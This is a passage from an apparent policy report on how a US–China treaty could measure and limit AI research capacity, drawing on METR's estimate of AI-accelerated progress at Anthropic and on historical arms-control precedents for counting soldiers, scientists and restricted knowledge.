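METR tried to find out how much all this automation speeds up progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They then compared progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

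| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

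The cause of the speedup is less certain than the speedup itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of it. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role.

If METR is right, AI must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the increase in labour from the speedup. If better methods and extra training compute each supplied half of the old rate of progress, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total without adding compute any faster. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, and the compute for experiments doesn't change, that takes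 3² = 9 times as much labour.

With different assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine, and she thinks the figure may now be about ten because researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring more people, however many it hired. Tadepalli argues that extra compute for experiments explains part of the acceleration. If so, AI has added less labour than Cotra calculates.

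Staff give similar figures, but their estimates are weak evidence. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was then as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

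### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Anthropic made redactions to keep useful information from competitors, but these removed most of the evidence supporting METR's main conclusions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

A treaty inspector could also report only a conclusion, as METR largely did, but then the rival state would have to trust the inspector. Full access might not settle the argument either, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

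Outsiders also see too few of the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimated speedup rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the estimate included Anthropic's newer internal models. Someone looking only at released models could conclude that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

Small differences like this matter if a rule takes effect at a particular number. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.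 METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Some policy proposals would nevertheless rely on thresholds. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. In a report on their case, IFP, an American think tank, found good evidence that developers are automating more of their research, but was less certain how much this speeds up progress or how dangerous it is. As of August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup.

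IFP proposes thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a developer crossed one, policy would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses for existing models. IFP also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China while the two countries prepare verification measures together. Its version of pacing therefore doesn't involve parity, and China would have reason to wonder whether the thresholds were meant to preserve the American lead.

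Better reporting would help, but it wouldn't by itself be enough for a treaty. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of this evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

### Is AI labour easier or harder to count?

A limit on a state's chips also limits how many AI agents it can run as researchers at once, and inspectors would not have to classify those agents by nationality or qualifications, as they might with human researchers. The same chips can serve customers or do research, and inspectors would have to monitor AI workloads to distinguish the two. But negotiators could cautiously assume that a state might use all its chips for research, which would at least give an upper limit on how many agents could do research with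 any given model.

That limit rises with every better model, even without more chips. In Sherburn's tests, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would be a 16-fold increase over a year if the trend continued. Measured by final scores on the same tasks, model performance has doubled only about every 15 months, with no change in the trend. Two states could therefore agree on the test and still disagree about how much research each chip can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

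Stealing a model could change the balance without changing either side's chips or staff. A stolen model that can do research would also give the thief some of the skill needed to train its successor. IFP recommends common security guidelines for protecting model weights (the learned parameters a thief would copy) and a government facility to test them. If both states instead used the same openly published model, equal chips would give them roughly equal AI labour.

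### Two states with equal chips and unequal models

Suppose states A and B each have 1,000 human researchers and the same number of chips, split the same way between experiments and research agents. B's agents do as much work as 9,000 people. A's model is twice as productive, so its agents do the work of 18,000.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Equal | Equal |
| Human researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
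| Work done by agents, in human researchers | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| Total research labour | 19,000 | 10,000 |

An agreement that counted chips and people would put the two at parity. But if research output rises with the square root of labour, A's output is

√(19,000 / 10,000) ≈ 1.4 times B's

To catch up, B would need about 40% more chips for both agents and experiments, or 9,000 more human researchers. If A's model also chose experiments so well that each chip-hour of testing was as useful as two of B's, A's advantage would be about 1.9-fold.

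The gap could then widen. Suppose B's methods improve sixfold a year and the speed of improvement is proportional to research output. A's methods would then improve nearly twelvefold, so after a year A would need about half as much compute as B for the same result. Discoveries may become harder as A moves ahead, which would slow the widening, but a better model would also make A's agents more productive.

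The example assumes that agents can do any job a person can. Suppose instead that people have to set the direction and check the results, and that each person can supervise only as much agent work as nine researchers would do. A's 1,000 people could then use only half of what their agents can produce, and A would lose its advantage until it hired more people or its model needed less supervision.

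### Treaties that count human researchers

If agents can replace most researchers, headcount is a poor measure of research capacity. In the example, doubling B's human staff to 2,000 would raise its output by only 5%, compared with 41% if B had no agents. A limit on headcount would also encourage developers to automate faster, since they could replace people with agents that the treaty didn't count.

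If people remain the bottleneck, negotiators would need to list only those who choose problems and judge results. That list would be much shorter than one of all technical staff, most of whom do work that agents are taking over.

Automation could let a state run a secret project with fewer people, so inspectors would be less likely to notice missing researchers or hear from a whistleblower. But the AI agents that replaced those people would need chips and electricity, which would make the project's data centre larger and easier to find.

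## How earlier treaties declared and limited skilled people and knowledge

Governments have counted and restricted skilled people in treaties since at least the end of the First World War, though never AI researchers. Headcounts have worked best when they supplemented limits on equipment and the states involved no longer wanted larger forces. Limits on research and training have delayed some states, but a state determined to keep a forbidden skill could usually find somewhere to practise it.

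### Counting soldiers in Central Europe

In October 1973 twelve members of NATO and all seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). The West sought parity. According to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981), each alliance would keep a total of no more than about 700,000 ground troops across the two Germanys, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. A declassified CIA cover note, *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks*, calls manpower the principal "currency" of the negotiations.

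The East accepted the common ceiling in principle in 1978, but the two sides never agreed on how many troops the East already had. The West first estimated 925,000, in 1973. The East gave no figure until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. Later that year the West updated its estimates, and the gap grew to more than 150,000.

| | Western figures | Eastern figures |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact ground troops, 1976 | About 960,000 | 805,000 |
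| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | More than 260,000 | 105,000 |

NATO had about 791,000 ground troops in the area. According to the Eastern figures, the two alliances were already close to parity, and the East at first proposed that both cut their forces by the same percentage. If the Western figures were right, such cuts would have preserved a large Eastern lead.

Brady suggests that much of the gap came from different counting rules. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted everyone doing a job that normally belonged to ground forces. A uniformed soldier who built roads might therefore appear in the Western total but not the Eastern one. Negotiators would face a similar choice between counting everyone on an AI developer's technical payroll and counting only those who do research.

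To find the source of the gap, the West asked for figures on individual divisions. The East refused, arguing that the West only wanted to learn how Eastern forces were organised. Both positions were reasonable, since figures detailed enough to settle the argument would also have been useful to an enemy. Even NATO members disagreed. In one declassified CIA document, Washington instructs its delegation to dispute the estimate of Eastern troops that most allies had accepted.

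The two sides also argued about whose troops to add together. The West wanted one ceiling for each alliance, so that one member could make up for another's cuts. The East wanted separate national ceilings, because West Germany supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area and could have expanded its army as allied troops left. A treaty between the United States and China would raise the same question about American companies' laboratories in London.

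By 1986 the gap had reached about 180,000. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*, Jonathan Dean, who had led the American delegation, blamed the deadlock mainly on the Soviet belief that secrecy gave them an advantage over open societies. He also thought Soviet divisions in East Germany might have fewer soldiers than Western intelligence assumed, which Moscow would not have wanted to admit.

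Dean's solution was to stop arguing about the starting figure. In December 1985 NATO proposed small initial cuts of 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops. Inspectors would then visit units to count the remaining troops. Another declassified CIA paper records that Washington had already explored a similar trade, which would have put off agreement on numbers in exchange for reductions that inspectors could verify. Neither attempt produced a treaty, and the talks closed in February 1989.

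The negotiators may have chosen the wrong measure by counting manpower. Bowman (1985), in *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, argued that manpower wasn't the main cause of instability. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks in the area, and Soviet troops sent home could return quickly by land, while American troops would have to cross an ocean. Equal numbers of AI researchers would likewise be a poor measure of parity if one side had far more chips.

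Days before the talks ended, the Warsaw Pact published its own troop figures for the whole of Europe. It put its own forces at 3.6 million and NATO's at 3.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. NATO had estimated 3.1 million for the Pact and about 2.2 million for itself. An Eastern official had privately warned colleagues that NATO already knew their numbers to within about 10,000 men, which suggests that the disagreement came more from definitions and politics than from poor intelligence.

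The two sides' equipment figures differed too. The Pact declared that it had 59,500 tanks, where NATO had estimated 51,500, and 71,600 artillery pieces, where NATO had estimated 43,400. But negotiators could define a tank by its weight and gun, and inspectors could then examine one. Within two years the two sides had a treaty that limited equipment.

### National ceilings after the Cold War

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. A separate agreement limited personnel, the *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces* (CFE-1A), which 29 states signed in Helsinki in July 1992. It lists a ceiling for each state. Russia could have 1.45 million personnel in the European area that the CFE treaty covered, Germany 345,000 and the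 United States 250,000. Iceland's ceiling was zero, and four former Soviet republics left theirs blank.

The agreement didn't aim at parity, so nobody had to settle the argument that had blocked MBFR. It defined who counted by listing categories. States counted full-time land-based military personnel and reservists called up for more than 90 days. They left out most naval personnel, internal security forces, troops under United Nations command and anyone passing through for a week or less.

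The drafters also anticipated relabelling, so if a state moved a unit into an organisation that the ceilings didn't cover, the unit's people still counted for at least another year. Other states could ask for evidence that the change was real. A treaty on AI researchers could use the same rule when a developer renames a department or transfers its staff to a contractor.

Each December the states exchanged figures for the following January, eventually broken down to individual brigades and air regiments. They had to give 42 days' notice before permanently adding 1,000 or more people to a brigade. Inspectors who came to count tanks also received a briefing on how many people served at the site and an explanation of any difference from the declared number. They could ask which buildings were barracks or dining halls.

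These checks were weaker than those on equipment. The declared figures were authorised strengths, so a brigade with 3,000 posts but only 2,400 soldiers would still report 3,000. The Act did not provide for a roll call. It was also only politically binding, and a state could raise its ceiling after 42 days if nobody objected.

CFE-1A worked well enough because most European armies were shrinking anyway and the CFE treaty already limited the weapons that extra soldiers would have used. The Act was to last as long as that treaty, which Russia stopped implementing in 2007 and left in 2023.

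Inspectors can count personnel during an equipment inspection with little extra effort, and an AI treaty with chip inspections could have them do the same. But tank crews live near their tanks, whereas a count at a data centre could miss the researchers who use the machines, because the people on site mostly keep them running and the researchers may work on another continent.

### Staff numbers in the biological weapons forms

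The closest precedent for a declaration of researchers comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no system for verifying the ban. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year on forms called confidence-building measures, which they expanded in 1991. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) reproduces the forms.

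Governments list their highest-security laboratories and describe any research programme on defence against biological weapons. For each main facility in such a programme, they report laboratory floor space, funding, scientific disciplines and the past year's publications. They also divide the staff into scientists, engineers, technicians and support workers. The guide includes an entry for the German military's microbiology institute in Munich:

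| Item | Declared figure |
|---|---|
| Total staff | 65 |
| Military / civilian | 41 / 24 |
| Scientists | 21 |
| Technicians | 38 |
| Administrative and support staff | 6 |
| Contractors | 4 |
| Laboratory floor space | 1,325 m² |
| Annual funding | About €5 million |

A similar form for a frontier developer could count research scientists, research engineers and data-centre engineers separately. Counting people by where they work would avoid arguments about nationality. The form would be fairly easy to complete, but it wouldn't show whether the scientists were working on something the treaty banned.

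Many governments don't file returns. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 returns for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024, out of 189 member states. In August 2025 the head of the convention's small support unit told members that 35 states had never filed, down from 62 in 2020, and that 65% of 2025's returns were restricted to member governments. His briefing appears in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a machine transcript. Some national officials lacked the legal authority to demand the information they needed from other parts of their government.

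Few governments read other states' returns closely. When the unit polled about 60 national officials, only 7% said they regularly looked at them, and 29% said they never did. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) also cites the lack of analysis, and doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate.

Unchecked returns are weak evidence of what a state is doing. The Soviet Union filed them in the late 1980s while running Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned about the programme mainly from defectors, and President Boris Yeltsin confirmed it in 1992.

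Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still discussing how to verify compliance. Talks on a binding system collapsed in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates in August reopened paragraphs they had already accepted informally. The working group's last planned session begins on 7 December, before a review conference in 2027.

Two rivals would presumably read each other's forms more carefully than 189 states do. But biological research is more like AI research than soldiering is, because small teams in ordinary-looking buildings do work that has both civilian and military uses. A programme as large as Biopreparat would be hard to run in secret now that satellites and intercepted messages reveal more, but a smaller one could still be left off a form.

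### The German army after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles went further than a declaration and limited how many Germans could train as soldiers. It capped the army at 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and abolished conscription. Ordinary soldiers had to serve for 12 years and new officers for 25. The treaty also restricted military schools to the number of students needed to fill vacancies and barred universities and shooting clubs from giving military training.

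The long terms of service were meant to prevent a trained reserve. In an army of constant size, the number of trained people who leave each year is

leavers per year = size of army / length of service

For an army of 100,000, this gives:

| Length of service | Trained men leaving each year | Total leaving in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2 years | 50,000 | 600,000 |
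| 12 years | 8,300 | 100,000 |

The treaty also let no more than 5% of the force leave early in any year, so that Germany could not quietly shorten the terms of service. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander, had first proposed an army of conscripts serving for one year. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, objected that Germany would then train a new army every year. Foch answered that long-serving professionals could become the officers and instructors of a much larger force.

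Both men identified a real problem. The cap did leave Germany with few trained reservists in the 1920s, but its army used the long terms to prepare for expansion. General Hans von Seeckt, its commander from 1920 to 1926, had soldiers learn the duties of ranks above their own. The treaty banned the General Staff, so the army did the same planning in a Troop Office, whose name hid its role, and trained staff officers at regional headquarters. It also sent men to the Soviet Union, where they learned to fly military aircraft at Lipetsk from 1925 and to use tanks at Kazan from 1929.

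Allied inspectors worked in Germany until January 1927. They could find and destroy guns, but they had much more difficulty proving that a lecture to a few officers was forbidden staff training. In March 1935 Hitler reintroduced conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions, although the Treaty of Versailles allowed only ten.

A state could not lawfully force AI researchers to stay with one employer for 12 years, but the formula is still useful because a count of current staff leaves out everyone who has learned the work and left. If a frontier developer has 1,000 researchers who stay for two years on average, then after ten years it will have about 5,000 former employees with frontier experience. Foch's objection also applies, since a developer under a headcount cap would keep its strongest people and train them to lead larger teams later.

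### Submarine designers in the Netherlands

Versailles also banned Germany from building or buying submarines, even for commercial use. In 1922 German shipyards, with support from the German navy, set up a design company in the Netherlands called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). IvS employed experienced German designers and sold their work to other countries. A Dutch yard built two submarines to its designs for Turkey, and yards in Finland and Spain built others. German naval personnel took part in the sea trials, so the navy gained practice in operating submarines as well as designing them.

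Of these boats, the Spanish one became the basis for Germany's Type I submarine, and the Finnish *Vesikko* for the smaller Type II. In June 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines again. The German navy commissioned its first new one, U-1, eleven days later.

Weapon designers can lose their skill if they stop practising for too long, as some nuclear laboratories feared after testing ended, but IvS kept its designers working continuously for 13 years. The Allies had no inspectors in Dutch offices, and the foreign customers could legally own everything they bought.

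AI researchers could use the same route more easily. They could join a foreign subsidiary or rent chips in a country outside the treaty, with no shipyard to attract attention. Rules that follow a state's citizens and companies abroad, as the American restrictions on helping Chinese chipmakers do, would close part of the gap, but enforcing them would still depend on someone noticing the work.

### Centrifuge research under the Iran nuclear deal

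In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal limited research by limiting the machines available for it. For ten years Iran could enrich uranium at its main plant, Natanz, with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1s. It could test only four types of more advanced centrifuge with uranium. It could link no more than ten IR-4s together, and had to wait eight and a half years before testing up to 30 IR-6s. Iran could not build up a stock of enriched uranium from any of this research.

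The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, could check these limits because centrifuges are physical machines in known halls. It also monitored the production of their rotor tubes. The limits affected learning because engineers have to run a new centrifuge for months to find out how it fails, and run a linked group to learn how the machines work together. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits until after the United States left the deal in May 2018.

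A limit on the chips available for AI experiments would work in a similar way. Developers need large tests to learn whether a method still works at scale, much as Iran needed linked centrifuges. But AI developers can learn more from small tests than centrifuge engineers can, and chips running a small test look the same as chips doing other work.

The deal also banned some work on weapons themselves. Section T of its first annex, which has no expiry date, lists four kinds of activity:

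- designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices
- developing or using explosive systems that detonate at several points at once and are suitable for a nuclear device
- developing or using high-speed cameras and other diagnostic equipment suitable for testing such a device
- developing or using neutron sources driven by explosives

Iran could ask the deal's joint commission for approval to use the explosive systems and diagnostic equipment for other purposes, since mining companies and universities use similar equipment. The deal made no such exception for the computer models.

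The parties disagreed about who, if anyone, should check Section T. In September 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that his agency had limited tools for checking it. Other parts of the deal obliged Iran to declare activities or give inspectors access, but he saw no such commitment in Section T. Russia held that checking it was not the agency's job. The United States argued that a ban without inspections was an empty promise. Some Western experts thought the agency could rely on its general right to request access to suspicious sites.

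Access would have helped somewhat with the explosive systems, which need test sites and leave debris. It would have helped much less with the computer models, because any capable computer can run a simulation and an engineer can delete the files afterwards. The ban on simulations is the part of the deal most like a ban on a type of AI research, and the inspectors had no agreed way to check it.

### Knowledge gained during a breach

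In 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in response to the American withdrawal. By 2021 it was running linked IR-6 centrifuges, enriching uranium to 60% and producing small amounts of uranium metal, which a state needs for the core of a bomb. Britain, France and Germany argued that this work was giving Iran knowledge that it could not give back. Under a restored deal Iran could ship its uranium abroad and dismantle its new centrifuges, but its engineers would remember how to build and run them.

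American officials tried to estimate how much difference the knowledge made. The original deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. In February 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials expected a restored deal to leave a significantly shorter time, because Iran's programme had advanced too far for them to recreate the full year. The estimate depended partly on whether Iran would destroy its advanced centrifuges or only store them, so the reduction doesn't measure knowledge alone.

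Supporters of restoring the deal replied that Iran needed machines as well as knowledge to enrich uranium. At the time Iran was probably only weeks away from having enough material for a bomb, so extending that to even six months would have been an improvement. Both sides were partly right, since the old limits could still slow Iran down, but by less than before.

Under a treaty with equal ceilings on chips, a state that broke its ceiling for several months would likewise keep any better training methods it had discovered, even after it returned to the ceiling. The Iran deal's only remedy for this kind of gain was to restore sanctions, a process that Britain, France and Germany triggered in 2025.

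### Bans on teaching

The UN Security Council has also tried to stop skills from reaching weapons programmes. In 2006 it called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that could contribute to sensitive nuclear work, and in 2009 it made a similar request about North Koreans. In March 2016, after another North Korean nuclear test, Resolution 2270 made the request about North Koreans binding.

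The resolution's examples of forbidden subjects include advanced physics, nuclear engineering, aerospace engineering, and advanced computer simulation "and related computer sciences". Eight months later, Resolution 2321 added several more branches of engineering and suspended most scientific cooperation with people sponsored by the North Korean state. Machine learning would probably fall within the computing clause, although the Council wrote it with weapon simulations in mind.

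No one keeps a full count of the students affected. States report on their own compliance, and until 2024 a UN panel of experts looked for violations. The panel found that a space-science training centre in India had accepted about 30 North Koreans over two decades. Outside researchers have also searched publications for violations. In 2018 Joshua Pollack and Scott LaFoy of the Middlebury Institute found about 1,300 scientific papers that North Koreans had written with foreign colleagues, and judged that about 100 had possible military significance. Most of the 1,300 had co-authors in China.

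That method can find teaching and joint research after the fact, but only if the participants publish. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and 11 governments have since set up their own monitoring team without the UN's authority.

National courts can also overturn such restrictions. The Netherlands responded to the Iran resolution by barring people of Iranian origin from certain nuclear sites and university courses unless they had an exemption. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this was unjustified discrimination, because the government hadn't shown why it needed to treat all Iranians differently.

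A teaching ban is easiest to apply to North Koreans, because few study abroad and almost all who do need their government's permission. Chinese students make up a large part of the American research workforce, so a similar ban on them would hurt the United States. AI is also easier to learn remotely than reactor engineering, because millions of people have taken online courses and anyone can practise on open models. A ban could still reduce the transfer of tacit know-how inside frontier laboratories, where people learn by working together.

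### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists had little work and sometimes went unpaid for months. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to states such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. In 1994 it began paying weapons scientists to do civilian research. A second centre opened in Kyiv soon afterwards.

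By the time Russia left in 2015, the Moscow centre had funded more than 2,700 projects and paid about 70,000 people, at a cost of more than $800 million, or around $12,000 per person over two decades. The centre has since operated from Kazakhstan. Scientists had to describe their weapons experience in their applications, and the centre's staff and auditors could visit projects and check how recipients spent the money.

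The numbers are hard to interpret because nobody knew how many weapons scientists there were in total. GAO found in 2001 that the US State Department lacked complete information on how many senior scientists there were and where they worked, and had no access to many important institutes under Russia's defence ministry. Recipients could also keep their jobs at weapons institutes while working part-time on civilian projects.

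A related programme of the US Energy Department shows how payments can go to the wrong people. In 2007 GAO examined records for about 6,450 people on 97 projects. More than half claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

Some evidence suggests that grants influenced where scientists were willing to work. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less willing, as the centres had hoped. But the survey measured only intentions, and scientists who won grants may already have differed from the others.

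A later study by the economist Ina Ganguli handles that problem better, though it covers a different programme. The financier George Soros gave small emergency grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists in the early 1990s, and Ganguli compared those who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed out. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to stay in science. The grants were not aimed at weapons experts, so the study can't show whether money stops people from helping a foreign weapons programme.

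If a treaty banned some AI research, states could use a similar centre to employ the people who had been doing it. But Soviet weapons scientists accepted modest grants because they had few alternatives, whereas leading AI researchers would have many. The Moscow centre's entire spending would cover only about eight of the $100 million signing bonuses that Altman said Meta had offered. Such a centre would be more useful for people whose skills were too narrow for other jobs. Like the Moscow centre, it would also give a rival's officials regular contact with researchers they might otherwise never meet.

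### The danger of naming experts

In March 2007 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on a list of people involved in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, including two scientists linked to suspected weapons research, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi. Attackers killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Abbasi survived the bombing of his car in November 2010, but an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025. An Israeli ambassador said that Israel had killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in its attacks that month.

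After attackers killed another scientist in January 2012, Iran told the United Nations that it suspected them of using the sanctions list and information from IAEA interviews to choose their targets. There is no public proof of this, and Israel may not have needed the list because it had its own sources, including an archive of nuclear documents that its agents took from Tehran in 2018. But suspicion alone can make a government less willing to name its experts. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the June 2025 attacks.

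The killings deprived Iran of experienced people and probably of some tacit know-how. Colleagues and students kept what they had already learned, and outside experts disagree about how long the delay will be. A state that wanted to harm a rival's AI programme might make the same calculation about a few hundred leading researchers.

Even declarations that leave out staff names can help an attacker. The German entry in the UN guide gives the institute's street address and map coordinates, and includes a list of publications with their authors' names. In August 2026, Iran submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities to the Biological Weapons Convention talks, according to CBW Events.

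Names make a declaration easier to check. When UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, the Security Council required Iraq to allow private interviews with anyone they chose. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, reported in January 2003 that Iraq had given his team the names of about 400 people from its past chemical, biological and missile programmes. Inspectors in the 1990s had collected more than 3,500 names from interviews and documents, so Blix's team could tell that the new list was far from complete. But the first 11 people the team asked to interview in Baghdad all said they would speak only at a government office or with an Iraqi official present.

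An AI treaty could reduce the risk by having the declaration list researchers by code number instead of name. Inspectors would see the matching names only on site, when they chose people to interview. The declaring state would still have to trust that a rival's inspectors did not memorise the names.

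## Proposals to restrict AI research and check compliance

The most detailed plan for restricting AI research is MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The treaty aims to halt progress, whereas a parity agreement would let two states continue developing AI but try to keep them level. States could check parts of a ban by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in known laboratories and reviewing the code for large training runs. Ruling out small secret projects would be much harder, because researchers made many past advances with only a few chips.

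### What the MIRI draft would ban

Scher and colleagues think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction, so they want to postpone it for decades if necessary. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allows smaller runs without approval.

Better methods would gradually defeat those limits. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations could match one of today's 10^24-operation models after

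ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

If methods improved sixfold a year, it would take about 2.6 years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Its Article VIII covers:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capability of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, which could let developers work outside monitored data centres
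- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. The treaty's technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled or banned. States would have to monitor controlled activities and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

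A version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further than the draft. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement in the methods for creating frontier models that makes AI more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it has no exemption for specific applications. It would clearly cover FlashAttention, a 2022 technique that speeds up part of the Transformer without changing its results. Under the draft, officials would first have to decide whether FlashAttention's saving was "dramatic".

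### Who would decide, and what states would do at home

The United States and China would hold most of the power. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that appoints the head of the technical body, and each could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could immediately change which research is restricted, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

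Training runs above 10^22 operations face stricter rules. They may use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors must both agree to each run in writing at the data centre. Either country could keep a new technique out of all these runs by refusing to list it. Outside these runs, research that Article VIII doesn't already cover stays legal unless both countries accept a new restriction.

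Article IX requires each state to put a domestic agency in charge of the ban. The agency would explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. It would also run a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The version of *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website would also track these researchers' whereabouts.

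### What would carry over to a parity agreement

An inspector checking a halt only has to decide whether a method is new, but parity allows both states to invent new methods. The inspector would then have to measure how much better one state's methods are than the other's, and the draft has no procedure for doing so.

A halt to research wouldn't produce parity either. If state A needs half as much compute as state B for the same result when they sign, a ban that both fully obeyed would stop the gap from growing but preserve A's advantage.

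The approved list could do more for parity than the ban. If both states had to use the same published methods in large runs, differences in algorithmic secrets would matter much less. But the leader would have to disclose its best methods for the list or stop using them in those runs, and its engineers would keep their tacit know-how either way.

Whistleblower protection and inspections carry over more easily, because they could help uncover undeclared chips as well as banned research. States could also keep the category of controlled research but drop the bans. Each would then tell the other which of its laboratories work on training methods, without promising to stop that work.

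### Looking for secret projects

Scher, who co-wrote the draft, later listed 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a research ban. Eight are meant to detect covert projects, twelve apply to declared organisations and five to declared chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous methods and models from being developed or spreading.

Whistleblowers can report things that satellites can't detect, such as the purpose of an experiment. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme as a model. It gives informants 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

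The main weakness is that somebody who knows about the violation has to be willing to report it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them in core roles. If each of n people who know about a project would report it with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

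1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 1%, a project with 287 people has a 94% chance of producing a report, and one with 20 people has an 18% chance. The real figures could be much lower, because a government can choose loyal staff and frighten the rest. Automation also reduces n, as AI agents take over people's work.

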